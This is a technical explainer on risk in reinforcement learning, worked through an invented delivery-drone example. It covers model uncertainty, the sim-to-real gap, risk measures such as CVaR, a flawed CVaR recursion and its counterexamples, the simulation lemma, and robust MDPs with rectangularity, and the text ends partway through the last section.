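# Forms of Risk in Reinforcement Learning: Uncertain Environments, Generalisation Failures and Transfer from Simulation

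## What an optimal policy is optimal for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what follows. Engineers use it to control drones and other robots, to play games and to train language models. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action or to probabilities over actions. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward on average in a particular model of the world. A policy that is optimal in the model can still fail in use.

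Most of the ideas can be explained with one invented example, in which a company wants a drone to carry parcels across a town. The mistakes a policy makes early in training would wreck real drones, so the company trains the policy in a simulator, a program that computes how a drone would move, and then copies the trained policy onto real drones.

### The decision problem

The standard description of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, writes it as five objects:

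- S, the set of states. A state holds everything that bears on what happens next: the drone's position, speed and tilt, its battery charge, where the buildings stand.
- A, the set of actions, here the thrust and tilt that the drone can command.
- P, the transition probabilities. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′ one step later.
- r, the reward for each such step.
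- p₀, the initial distribution, which gives the probability of each starting state: which depot, which address, how full a battery.

"Markov" means that the current state and action settle the probabilities of the next state, so that the earlier history adds nothing.

The delivery drone's rewards can be taken from *WAND* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small drone to fly through obstacles in wind. That drone received 100 points for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision, plus smaller terms for things like speed and clearance. The example here uses only the two large values.

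The return of a flight is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted more: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ, the discount factor, is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a delivery after 15 steps returns 100 × 0.99¹⁵, or about 86, and a delivery after 17 steps about 84, so the drone does better by delivering sooner. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, that discounting amounts to assuming that the task has a probability of 1 − γ of ending at every step. With γ = 0.99, the agent in effect plans for about a hundred steps.

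Because chance enters each step, the return differs from flight to flight even when the policy stays the same. It is a random quantity, and its average is the expected return. (Some authors use "return" for the average itself, which hides exactly the thing that matters when flights go wrong.) The goal of training is then

max over π of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ], with s₀ from p₀, aₜ from π and sₜ₊₁ from P

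where π stands for the policy and E for the average over all the flights that π, P and p₀ can produce.

Nobody solves this exactly for a drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the training of Swift, a racing drone that won most of its races against each of three human champions. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. The training algorithm lets the current policy fly, compares the results with the predictions of a second neural network, and makes the actions that did better than predicted more likely. Murphy notes that, for many kinds of policy, methods of this family provably reach a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves but that may not be the best one. "Optimal" is therefore an idealisation, but the failures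 that follow would remain even if training had found the best policy.

### What the agent cannot observe

The formula assumes that the agent observes the whole state, but a real drone never does. Its camera shows one side of a building, and its sensors are noisy. This kind of problem is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). What happens still depends on the state, but the agent receives only an observation that depends on the state. Many states can fit the same observation. In Murphy's example, a picture of a door could match any number of places in a building, each calling for a different move. The best action therefore depends on the whole history of observations and actions. In principle, the agent should keep a probability for every possible hidden state and update it with each observation, but computing an optimal policy that way is infeasible for most sizeable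 problems. In practice, engineers give the policy its last few observations or use a recurrent neural network, which retains information from earlier steps.

A drone's camera does not show the wind, for example, so at the mouth of an alley the drone may receive the same picture whether the wind blows from the left or the right, yet need a different path in each case. Tang and colleagues added a network that estimates the push of the wind from the drone's last ten readings of its own thrust, tilt, acceleration and velocity. In a simulated test, they fixed the obstacles and blew a crosswind of 7.5 metres per second from one side, then from the other. A policy given this estimate reached the goal in all 40 flights and switched sides around the central obstacles when the wind reversed. A comparison policy that corrected its commanded acceleration for the wind but ignored the wind when choosing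 its route succeeded in 12 of 20 flights in one wind and none of 20 in the other. The first policy had also trained with an extra penalty for flying close to obstacles on the side toward which the wind pushed, and without that penalty the estimate helped little.

### Four conditions

An optimal policy is optimal in practice under four conditions: the goal is to maximise the average return, the model is correct, nothing outside the model intervenes, and the situations encountered in use resemble those in training. These conditions correspond to the symbols E, P and p₀ in the formula.

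An optimal policy maximises the average return. Suppose the drone can fly through a narrow alley and deliver in 15 steps, or go around and deliver safely in 17. In the alley it hits a wall on 1% of flights, about halfway along, for a discounted penalty of 46.1. The alley's expected return is 0.99 × 86.0 − 0.01 × 46.1, or 84.7, while the detour's is 84.3. The optimal policy therefore takes the alley, and one flight in a hundred hits a wall even though a safe route is available. The alley remains optimal up to a crash rate of about 1.3%.

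If the company raised the penalty to 500, the threshold would fall to about 0.3% but would not disappear. As long as the objective is an average, saving two steps will justify some rate of crashes. Under a different objective, such as conditional value at risk (the average over the worst few per cent of flights), the detour would be optimal. Swift is similarly indifferent to risk on a real track. Kaufmann and colleagues observe that human pilots with a clear lead slow down to avoid a crash, while Swift flies for the fastest expected time whatever the state of the race, and so may risk too much when ahead and too little when behind.

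Suppose the simulator puts the alley's crash rate at 1% but the true rate is 3%, because real air swirls between the walls. The alley is then worth 82, while the detour is still worth 84. The policy still flies the alley, and it is still optimal for its training objective, which contains only the simulator's P. Grand-Clément gives a minimal example with a single decision point. One action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad state otherwise, and the other action has the two probabilities swapped. If the model has p = 0.6 but the true value is 0.4, the best policy in the model is the worst one available. If the true value were 0.49, the same policy would still be the wrong one, but it would lose very little.

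A model can also predict typical flights accurately but not rare ones. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained several racing policies in simulation and flew them at a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, where their drone beat three human world champions. Real completion times were close to the simulated averages, but simulated crash rates were less accurate because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's camera-based position estimates. Such differences between the simulator and the real world are called the reality gap.

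Some events are missing from the model altogether, such as a motor failing, a sensor drifting or another company's drone coming round the corner. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) sorts such mismatches by the part of the MDP they affect: the agent may misread the state, the motors may carry out a different action from the one the policy chose, or the environment may respond differently from how the model predicts. Swift had no information about its opponent, and it lost ten of its 25 races. Four of those losses ended in a collision with the other drone, but four others ended in a collision with a gate. Bahnam and colleagues' drone won the solo time trial but came third when four autonomous drones flew at once, because it had no means of avoiding the others.

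The line between a wrong model and an outside intervention depends partly on what the model includes. Tang and colleagues included wind in their simulator, which made it part of P. In real indoor flights, with fans blowing at up to about 7 metres per second, their drone reached its goal in 18 of 20 attempts, against 10 to 13 for the three systems they compared it with. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. More test flights in the alley will correct a wrong crash rate, but solo flights can't show how another drone behaves, however many are flown.

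Last, the flights in use may come from different places than the flights in training. Suppose the simulator held only low suburban streets, and the company sends the drone to a district of towers and cranes. The simulated physics may still be right, but p₀ has changed, or more broadly the context, meaning the features that stay fixed during a flight, such as the street plan. Grand-Clément distinguishes an optimal policy, which need only act well in the states it can reach from the starting states in p₀, from a "uniformly optimal" policy, which is optimal from every starting state. For small problems with a known P, the classical algorithms mostly find a uniformly optimal policy. A neural network trained on simulated flights has no such guarantee, because it has learned only from the states it visited. Kaufmann and colleagues report that Swift, unlike the human pilots, was not trained to recover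 from a crash, and that its perception can fail if the track's appearance changes, for instance with the light.

### Inherent and model uncertainty

The alley example involves two kinds of uncertainty, which García and Fernández (2015) distinguish in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Inherent uncertainty comes from the randomness of the system itself and would remain even if every transition probability were known exactly. Parameter uncertainty, which others call model uncertainty, comes from not knowing those probabilities. The two kinds are also called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More flips improve the estimate of the chance of heads but do not make the next flip any less random.

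If the drone company makes 100 test flights through the alley and sees one crash, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true crash rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. The break-even rate of 1.3% lies well inside that interval, so the company does not yet know which route has the higher expected return. After 10,000 flights and 100 crashes, the interval shrinks to roughly 0.8% to 1.2%, which is below the break-even rate, so the alley has the higher expected return. Little model uncertainty remains, but the drone still crashes once in a hundred flights, and more data will not lower that rate.

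*Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes danger due to model uncertainty from danger due to chance by whether it would disappear if the agent fully understood the world. A fixed wall is no longer a danger once a drone knows about it and can fly around it, but a gust that may or may not come is still dangerous. During learning, every danger involves some model uncertainty, and some also involve chance.

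How much randomness a model contains depends partly on the modeller. *E2E-Fly* (2026), another drone-training system, uses a transition function that gives exactly one next state for each state and action, so the dynamics contain no randomness after take-off. This is a reasonable way to model the physics of a quadrotor in still air, but it means that any randomness in a real flight becomes an error in the model.

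*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) points out that gathering data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which here is uncertainty about the model. To handle inherent uncertainty, the company has to change its objective and accept a lower average in exchange for fewer bad flights. To handle model uncertainty, it can collect more data or look for a policy that does tolerably well across a set of plausible models, called an uncertainty set. Collecting more data isn't an option in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent has to work from a fixed set of recorded flights.

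Two other dangers are separate from all of this. An agent that learns on real hardware can do damage while exploring, even if it ends up with a good policy. For example, a helicopter trying random actions can crash repeatedly. A badly written reward can also make the optimal policy do something its designers never wanted, even if the model is perfect and every flight goes as predicted.

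## When the best average hides bad outcomes

A drone that takes the alley runs an avoidable risk even if the company knows the crash rate exactly. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, made this point early, with a small example that García and Fernández reproduce. The example has three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ, but its worst possible return is 44 + 2γ. The second always returns 310 + 2γ. An agent that maximises the expected return picks the first policy, which gains one point on average but may return 266 points less than the second guarantees.

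### Measures of risk

To avoid such a choice, the agent needs another way to score a distribution of returns. The table compares two policies under the criteria most common in the literature. Policy A returns 100 on 98% of runs and −1,000 on the other 2%. Policy B always returns 70. In the table, R is the return, E the average, Var the variance and P a probability.

| Criterion | Formula | Policy A | Policy B |
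|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | E[R] | 78 | 70 |
| Variance penalty, β = 0.001 | E[R] − β Var(R) | 54.3 | 70 |
| Exponential utility, β = −0.001 | (1/β) log E[exp(βR)] | 60.7 | 70 |
| Worst case | the lowest possible R | −1,000 | 70 |
| Value at risk (VaR), α = 5% | the largest z with P(R < z) ≤ α | 100 | 70 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR), α = 5% | the average of R over the worst α of runs | −340 | 70 |

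The variance of A is 23,716, so any β above about 0.00034 makes the variance penalty favour B. But as García and Fernández point out, variance counts unusually high returns as heavily as unusually low ones. Suppose policy C returns 70 on 98% of runs and 1,170 on the rest. It never does worse than B, yet it has the same variance as A, and with β = 0.001 it scores 68.3, which is below B. García and Fernández add that maximising the mean minus the variance is NP-hard in MDPs in general, so no efficient method for it is known.

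Exponential utility avoids the mistake with C because a higher return always raises the score. For β close to zero, it is roughly E[R] + (β/2) Var(R), so a small negative β acts like a mild variance penalty. A more negative β moves the score toward the worst case. At β = −0.01, for example, policy A scores about −609. However, Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, saw no obvious way to turn exponential utility into a model-free algorithm, one that learns from experience without first estimating the transition probabilities, so they changed the learning rule instead. An ordinary agent corrects its estimates by the difference between predicted and actual outcomes, and theirs gives that difference more weight when the outcome is worse than predicted.

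A ranks first by value at risk at α = 5%. Its score is 100 because disasters happen on only 2% of runs, and the measure doesn't depend on how bad the returns below the 5% mark are. The score would still be 100 if a disaster lost a million points. At α = 1%, it drops to −1,000.

CVaR averages everything below the mark. The worst 5% of A's runs consist of the 2% that end in disaster and another 3% that return 100, so

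CVaR at 5% = (0.02 × (−1,000) + 0.03 × 100) / 0.05 = −340.

At α = 100% CVaR is the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks toward zero it approaches the worst case. For policy A it climbs from −1,000 at α = 2% to 78 at α = 100%, and B scores higher at every α below about 73%. There is a second way to write CVaR, which turns out to be the useful one for planning:

CVaR at α = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[(η − R)₊] }

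Here η is a threshold and (η − R)₊ is the shortfall, the amount by which a run's return falls below the threshold, or zero if it does not. The best threshold is the value at risk, which is 100 for policy A. The shortfall is 1,100 on 2% of runs and zero on the rest, so it averages 22. The result is again 100 − 22/0.05 = −340.

A company can also keep the average as its objective and set a limit on one of these measures, for instance by choosing the policy with the highest mean among those whose 5% CVaR is above zero. Either way, someone has to choose α, β or the limit. B averages 8 points less per run than A, and whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how much damage a disaster would do and whether the company could withstand it.

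### Planning for the worst case

The worst-case criterion is the easiest to build into a learning algorithm. Standard Q-learning keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action, an estimate of the expected return from taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the entry a little toward r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Lucky and unlucky outcomes average out over many visits. Heger's version, Q̂-learning, replaces the small adjustment with a minimum:

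Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) )

An entry can fall but never rise. If the entries start high enough, they fall to the return the agent can guarantee in the worst case. A single gust that throws the drone against a wall therefore permanently lowers an entry, even if such a gust comes only once in a million flights.

That is a serious defect wherever every route carries some tiny danger, because then every route looks about equally terrible and the agent has little reason to head for the goal. García and Fernández report that Gaskett (2003) tested Q̂-learning in a world with a cliff and random movement, and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good. Gaskett tried a compromise in which the agent learns from

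r + γ [ (1 − β) max Q(s′, a′) + β min Q(s′, a′) ],

as if it might sometimes follow up with the worst action available. With β = 0 this is ordinary Q-learning. With β = 0.5 the agent was still about as pessimistic as under Q̂-learning, though it did reach the goal in some cases, which the Q̂-learning agent did not. Heger also proposed a milder criterion that ignores returns rarer than a chosen probability α. This is value at risk in all but name, and it has the same blind spot for disasters rarer than α.

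### Why CVaR needs a memory

CVaR avoids both extremes, but it breaks a property that most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on. When the objective is the average return, at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state. Under CVaR, the best action can also depend on the rewards already collected.

A drone makes a delivery in two legs, without discounting. On the first leg, 10% of flights are delayed and lose 100 points, and the others lose nothing. Every flight then reaches the same corner with the same battery charge. From there the drone can take a safe route worth 0 points, or a shortcut that earns 50 points with probability 80% and loses 100 with probability 20%. The company wants the best CVaR at α = 20%.

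- If the drone always takes the safe route, the CVaR is −50.
- If it always takes the short cut, the CVaR is −110.
- If it takes the short cut only after a delay, the CVaR is −40. The worst 20% of flights then consist of 2% that return −200, 8% that return −50 and 10% that return 0.

A delayed flight is already among the worst 20%, so only its contribution to their average matters, and the short cut gains 20 points on average. After a clean first leg, however, the short cut might push a good flight into the worst 20%. The best policy therefore depends on whether the flight was delayed, which can't be determined from the drone's position alone. Choosing at random at the corner would not solve this problem.

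When the threshold η in the formula is fixed, maximising CVaR means minimising the average shortfall below η. Ordinary planning can do this if the agent knows how far above or below the threshold it is, so in 2011 Bäuerle and Ott added the running total of rewards to the state. Their method finally searches for the best η, which is 0 in the delivery example. After a delay, the expected shortfall is 100 on the safe route and 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 200 = 80 on the short cut, so the short cut is better. After a clean leg, it is 0 on the safe route and 20 on the short cut, so the safe route is better. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) similarly explains that CVaR is a property of all the returns possible at the start, and that the running total lets the agent see how its present choices affect that original distribution.

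In *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) set out to fix this method's practical flaws. In Bäuerle and Ott's version, the agent's only feedback is a penalty for the shortfall at the end of the run, which does not show which of its many steps caused the loss. The problem is worse in a task without an end, because each round of planning multiplies the estimated values by γ and adds no reward. Muni and colleagues prove that the only bounded solution is then zero everywhere, which is useless for choosing actions. The original method works only for a narrow class of unbounded value functions, and it is hard to keep a neural network inside that class.

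Their repair is to pay out the shortfall as it changes. If z is the running total minus the threshold, and x₋ is the size of x when it is negative and zero otherwise, the reward for a step becomes

z₋ − (z + r)₋.

With the threshold at 0, a delay in the delivery example now brings −100 immediately, and a successful shortcut afterwards brings +50. The sum is unchanged, but the agent gets each part at the step that caused it. With this change, planning converges to the right answer from any bounded starting guess. The extra variable is continuous, so the algorithms divide it into a grid, and Muni and colleagues bound the resulting error. One training run covers every starting threshold, and therefore every risk level α.

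The delivery example also shows why some researchers avoid this kind of objective altogether. Suppose someone recalculates after the delay and asks only about the worst 20% of what can still happen. The safe route gives −100 and the short cut −200, so the planner would drop the very plan that was optimal at the start. An objective that never causes such a reversal is called time consistent. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, use a time-consistent objective, which applies a risk measure ρ at every step instead of to the total. For costs Z₁, Z₂, Z₃ and so on, the score is

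Z₁ + ρ₁( Z₂ + ρ₂( Z₃ + … ) ).

Standard step-by-step planning works for this score, and an optimal policy needs only the current state. But the score no longer measures the worst fraction α of complete runs. In the delivery example, using a 20% CVaR at each step always leads to the safe route, which leaves the CVaR of the whole flight at −50 instead of −40. The caution compounds over many steps. A 5% CVaR at each of two steps can put a lot of weight on runs in which both steps go badly, which happens once in 400. Muni and colleagues, who prefer the CVaR of the total, consider such policies hard to interpret and often too conservative.

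### A recursion over risk levels and its correction

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, proposed a different extra variable, the risk level itself. They started from a third description of CVaR, as the lowest average return an adversary can force by multiplying the probability of any run by up to 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to one. CVaR is therefore also a form of protection against errors in the model.

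The adversary's work can be split into steps. Let y be the current risk level, and let ξ(s′) be the factor by which the adversary multiplies the probability of moving to s′. Written for rewards, the recursion is

V(s, y) = max over a, min over ξ of Σ P(s, a, s′) ξ(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′, y ξ(s′)) ]

where each ξ(s′) is between 0 and 1/y and the new probabilities sum to one. The risk level changes along the way. In the delivery example it starts at 20%. All of the delayed flights belong to the worst 20%, so after a delay the level rises to 100% and the drone simply maximises its average. After a clean leg it falls to about 11%, and the drone plays safe. The recursion gives −40, which is correct.

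The recursion was attractive because it tracks a risk level, which stays between 0 and 1, rather than a running total of rewards, which can take a huge range of values. A single table was also supposed to hold the best policy for every α. Chow and colleagues stated theorems that the recursion has exactly one solution, that this solution equals the best achievable CVaR, and that a policy read off from it is optimal. Several other groups built algorithms on these results.

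The theorems about optimality are wrong. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample with a single decision. Two starting states are equally likely, and α is 50%. The second state always returns 10. In the first, the agent can take a safe action that returns 0, or a gamble that returns −50 with probability 40% and 100 with probability 60%. The safe action gives a CVaR of 0 and the gamble gives −14, so the best achievable value is 0, but the recursion gives 4.

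The extra 4 points come from the order of the moves. The agent actually commits to a policy first, and the adversary then picks the worst reweighting for that policy. In the recursion, the adversary fixes the reweighting first, and the agent picks its action in response. If the adversary puts all the weight on the first state, which is the worst case for the safe action, the agent gambles and averages 40. If it puts only 40% of the weight there, which is the worst case for the gamble, the agent plays safe and gets 6. The adversary's best choice is 60%, which leaves the agent with 4. No actual policy can achieve this value, because it would have to switch between gambling and playing safe in the same state based on a reweighting that exists only in the calculation.

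Hau and colleagues claim that in some MDPs, at some risk levels, the recursion's value is strictly higher than the best achievable CVaR, however finely the algorithm divides up the risk levels. The recursion does not fail in the delivery example. It also gives the exact CVaR of a fixed policy whose actions do not depend on the risk level, which they suspect is why the error went unnoticed for years. A similar recursion for value at risk does find the optimal policy, because it maximises over risk levels instead of minimising, and the order of two maximisations does not affect the result. Methods that track the running total of rewards are unaffected.

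In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, Godbout and Durand (2025) prove that, for deterministic policies that choose an action from the state and the current risk level, the recursion never assigns a value below the policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is. The value is exact if and only if some worst-case reweighting of complete runs can be broken into steps along which the policy would still choose the same actions. In their version of the counterexample, which adds a third action, the recursion's policy at α = 50% reaches the first state with a risk level of 50% and plays safe. The true worst case for playing safe puts all the weight on that state, which means a risk level of 100%, and at that level the policy would have gambled. The condition for exactness therefore fails, and the third action would have been better.

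Godbout and Durand also prove that, in general, a single table cannot work for every α. In the same example, the best policies for α = 25%, 50% and 75% all arrive in the first state with a risk level of 50%, but each requires a different action there. They conclude that practitioners should train a separate policy for each risk level they care about. This advice applies to policies that use the risk level as their extra variable. Muni and colleagues can cover all risk levels in one run because their policies use the running total instead.

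### Learning from the worst runs

A drone with a neural network for a policy has no table to fill in, and the usual approach is a policy gradient, which adjusts the network directly after each batch of runs. For CVaR, the standard method flies N runs, finds the empirical α-quantile q of their returns, and changes the network's parameters θ in the direction

(1/αN) Σ over runs with R ≤ q of (R − q) Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ).

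The last part is the direction that makes a run's actions more likely. Since R − q is negative or zero, the update makes the actions in the worst runs less likely, especially for those furthest below q.

With α = 5%, the method discards 95% of the flights, so it needs about twenty times as many for the same amount of information. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls the second problem "blindness to success" and demonstrates it in a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step loses one point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where a guard appears in 20% of runs and takes 32 points on average. This path has a better average return than the long one but a worse CVaR. Early in training, the worst 5% of runs are those that met the guard or never reached the target. The method therefore discards any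 run that reaches the target by the long path, and never learns from the behaviour it is meant to find.

Learning can stop altogether when many runs share the lowest return. In the maze, up to 90% of runs under the standard method reached neither the guard nor the target, so they had identical low returns. The worst runs then all have a return R equal to the quantile q, so R − q is zero for each of them and the update vanishes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that if a fraction β of runs share the lowest return, with β greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates of N runs each is at most n exp(−2N(β − α)²). With α = 5%, β = 25% and 400 runs per update, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

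The remedy has two parts. Training begins with α = 100%, so the agent first learns from all its runs how to reach the target. α then falls gradually to its intended value. Meanwhile, a sampler learns which conditions are dangerous and produces them more often, and a correction keeps the objective the same. Sampling directly from the worst α of runs would cut the variance of the update by at least a factor of 1/α, which makes up for the discarded data. In the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, the combination learned faster than the standard method and ended with a better CVaR and mean. It requires control over training conditions such as wind, which is possible in a simulator but not with a real drone.

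*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) does not use that control. It relies on the fact that CVaR at α is the average of the values at risk at all levels from 0 to α. Value at risk has a valid recursion, so an agent can learn it from every run, good or bad. The update is a weighted sum of the usual CVaR gradient and a gradient for these values at risk. Both gradients optimise the same quantity, so the objective does not change.

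Tests of the new method used 20 runs per update and ten random seeds per task. At α = 10%, the plain CVaR gradient learns from only two of those runs. In a maze where the short path crosses a square with a random reward (standard deviation 30), the plain gradient failed to learn a reasonable policy, while the new method quickly learned to take the safe path. Return capping, which replaces every return above a threshold with the threshold itself, also earned high returns but did not find the safe path with every seed. In a simulated moon landing at α = 20%, touching down on the right half of the ground added a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. Only the new method came close to landing on the left every time, and it had the highest CVaR. In a pole-balancing task, the plain CVaR gradient slowly learned to avoid the noisy region. The new method also avoided it and earned a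 high return.

In the landing and balancing tasks, the added noise averages zero, so an agent can avoid it without losing expected reward. These two tests therefore can't show how much return a cautious policy would give up when safer behaviour lowers expected reward. Luo and Delage also consider only policies that depend on the current state alone, which would rule out the best plan in the two-leg delivery. Whether the value-at-risk part of their update converges from an arbitrary starting point is an open question. However, its weight can shrink to zero during training, and the method then has the same convergence properties as the plain CVaR gradient.

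## When the model is wrong

A drone that maximises CVaR still relies on its model to estimate the probability of a crash. If that estimate is too low, the worst 5% of real flights will be worse than the worst 5% of simulated ones. As Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, model-based methods usually estimate the model from data and then plan as if the estimate were accurate. The harm this does depends on how far an error in one step spreads into later steps.

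### How small errors add up

Suppose two models have the same rewards, all between 0 and 1, but different transition probabilities. Under a fixed policy, the L1 distance between their next-state distributions (the sum of the absolute differences) is at most ε in every state. This distance counts misplaced probability twice, once in the next state that loses it and once in the one that gains it, so with ε = 0.01 at most half a per cent of the probability is misplaced.

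The simulation lemma bounds the resulting difference in the policy's expected return. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits it to Kearns and Singh, who proved it in 2002. The proof is short:

1. The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. So V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P(s, s′) V(s′) in one model, and V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ P̂(s, s′) V̂(s′) in the other.
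2. Subtracting one from the other removes the rewards and leaves two terms: γ Σ (P − P̂) V(s′) and γ Σ P̂ (V(s′) − V̂(s′)).
3. The first term is the cost of misplacing probability once. At most ε/2 of the probability moves, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), so this term is at most γε / (2(1 − γ)).
4. The second term is a discounted average of the errors at the next states. If D is the largest error in any state, this term is at most γD.
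5. Therefore D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)) + γD, and solving for D gives D ≤ γε / (2(1 − γ)²).

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, one step contributes at most 0.495, and accumulation over later steps multiplies this by 100, giving a bound of 49.5 out of a possible 100. With γ = 0.9, the same ε gives a bound of only 0.45 out of a possible 10. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so it is largest for long tasks.

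This is a worst-case bound, not a typical loss, and even the worst case is milder than 49.5. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the proof charges for a fresh error at every step, even on runs where the two models have already parted ways. They track the overlap between the two distributions instead, which after t steps is still at least (1 − ε/2)ᵗ. With correct rewards, the largest possible error is then

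1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)),

or 33.1 in the example. A pair of two-state models reaches this figure exactly. In one, the agent stays forever in a state that pays 1 point per step. In the other, it slips with probability 0.005 per step into a state that pays nothing and has no exit.

Most errors do far less harm because they happen less often or the agent can recover from them. When the alley's true crash rate was 3% and the simulator's was 1%, the L1 error was 0.04, four times as large as in this example. But the alley's expected return fell by less than 3 points, because the error affected only one step of a short flight.

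The lemma compares one policy in two models, but the company wants to know how much it loses by training in the wrong model. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most twice the value error, D. The factor is two because the policy that is best in reality can look up to D worse in the model than it is, and the policy that scores highest in the model can look up to D better. The second error is common because choosing the highest-scoring policy in a flawed model favours policies whose scores are too high, an effect called simulation optimisation bias.

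A bound on the error in every state is also hard to obtain, since recorded flights provide little information about places where no drone has flown. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives a second version of the lemma with two terms, one for the error of the learned model and one for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. The guarantee weakens as that difference grows.

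### Planning against a set of models

A robust MDP replaces the single estimate, called the nominal model, with an uncertainty set 𝒫 of models that the company considers possible. The objective becomes

max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ].

One can read this as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and an adversary, often called nature, then picks the model in 𝒫 under which that policy does worst. The idea goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973, and most current work builds on two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. When 𝒫 contains every distribution within some distance of the nominal one, many authors call the approach distributionally robust reinforcement learning.

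Suppose a risky action pays 10 with probability p and −10 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 6. The risky action has an expected value of 20p − 10. If the estimate is p = 0.9, this is 8, so an ordinary planner chooses the risky action. If p could be as low as 0.75, the worst-case expected value is only 5, so a robust planner chooses the safe action. The two actions have equal expected value at p = 0.8.

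At 95% confidence, 27 successes in 30 trials would support a lower limit of about 0.75 on the success probability. After 270 successes in 300 trials, the lower limit would be about 0.86, the guarantee would be 7.2, and the robust planner would also choose the risky action. Grand-Clément notes that if an uncertainty set contains the true model with probability 95%, the robust policy earns at least its computed worst case with probability 95% or more.

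Someone willing to assign probabilities to p would choose by expected value instead. In a single decision, this depends only on the average of p, so if that average is 0.9, the risky action is worth 8 however wide the spread. The robust planner gives up 2 expected points to raise the guarantee from 5 to 6. This makes sense for a company that has to promise a minimum, or that has no basis for judging some values of p more likely than others.

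For a task with many steps, the robust Bellman equation puts the same comparison inside the usual planning rule:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

Here 𝒫(s, a) is the set of possible distributions over the next state. The algorithm starts from any table of values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, shrinking the remaining error by a factor of γ each round. This gives ordinary planning when 𝒫(s, a) contains only the estimated distribution, and Heger's worst-case criterion when it contains every distribution over the next states that can occur.

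### Rectangularity

The equation takes a separate minimum for each state and action, which assumes that the adversary can combine any distribution allowed at one state-action pair with any allowed at another. This assumption is called sa-rectangularity. Under the weaker assumption of s-rectangularity, the adversary still chooses separately in each state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may be linked.

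Rectangularity makes planning tractable because the adversary's choice of distribution in one state doesn't restrict its choices in other states. For a fixed policy, the adversary therefore faces an ordinary MDP, where each action is a choice of distribution and the reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. Step-by-step planning can then find the worst distribution for every state.

Without rectangularity, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément's proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, starts from the Hamiltonian cycle problem, the problem of deciding whether a route along a town's one-way streets can visit every junction exactly once and end where it began. Each junction becomes a state, and the agent has no choices. It earns 1 point whenever it is at the starting junction. The adversary sets the probability of taking each street, and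 these probabilities must sum to one over the streets into each junction as well as over the streets out of it.

That constraint links the states. The adversary tries to keep the agent away from the start, but with n junctions the average time between visits cannot exceed n steps. The agent's return can fall as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) only if every round trip takes exactly n steps, which is possible only if the town has the required route. A fast method for computing worst cases would therefore also solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

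How the adversary's choices are linked can matter more than how uncertain each probability is. In Grand-Clément's example, two actions reach the good state with probabilities p and 1 − p. If the agent returns to the decision point each time and collects 1 point per visit to the good state, with γ = 0.9, knowing whether p is 0 or 1 would let it earn 4.74.

- Under sa-rectangularity, the adversary can make both actions lead to the bad state, so every policy has a guarantee of 0.
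- If both actions share one p, which may be anything from 0 to 1, tossing a coin at each decision guarantees 2.37.
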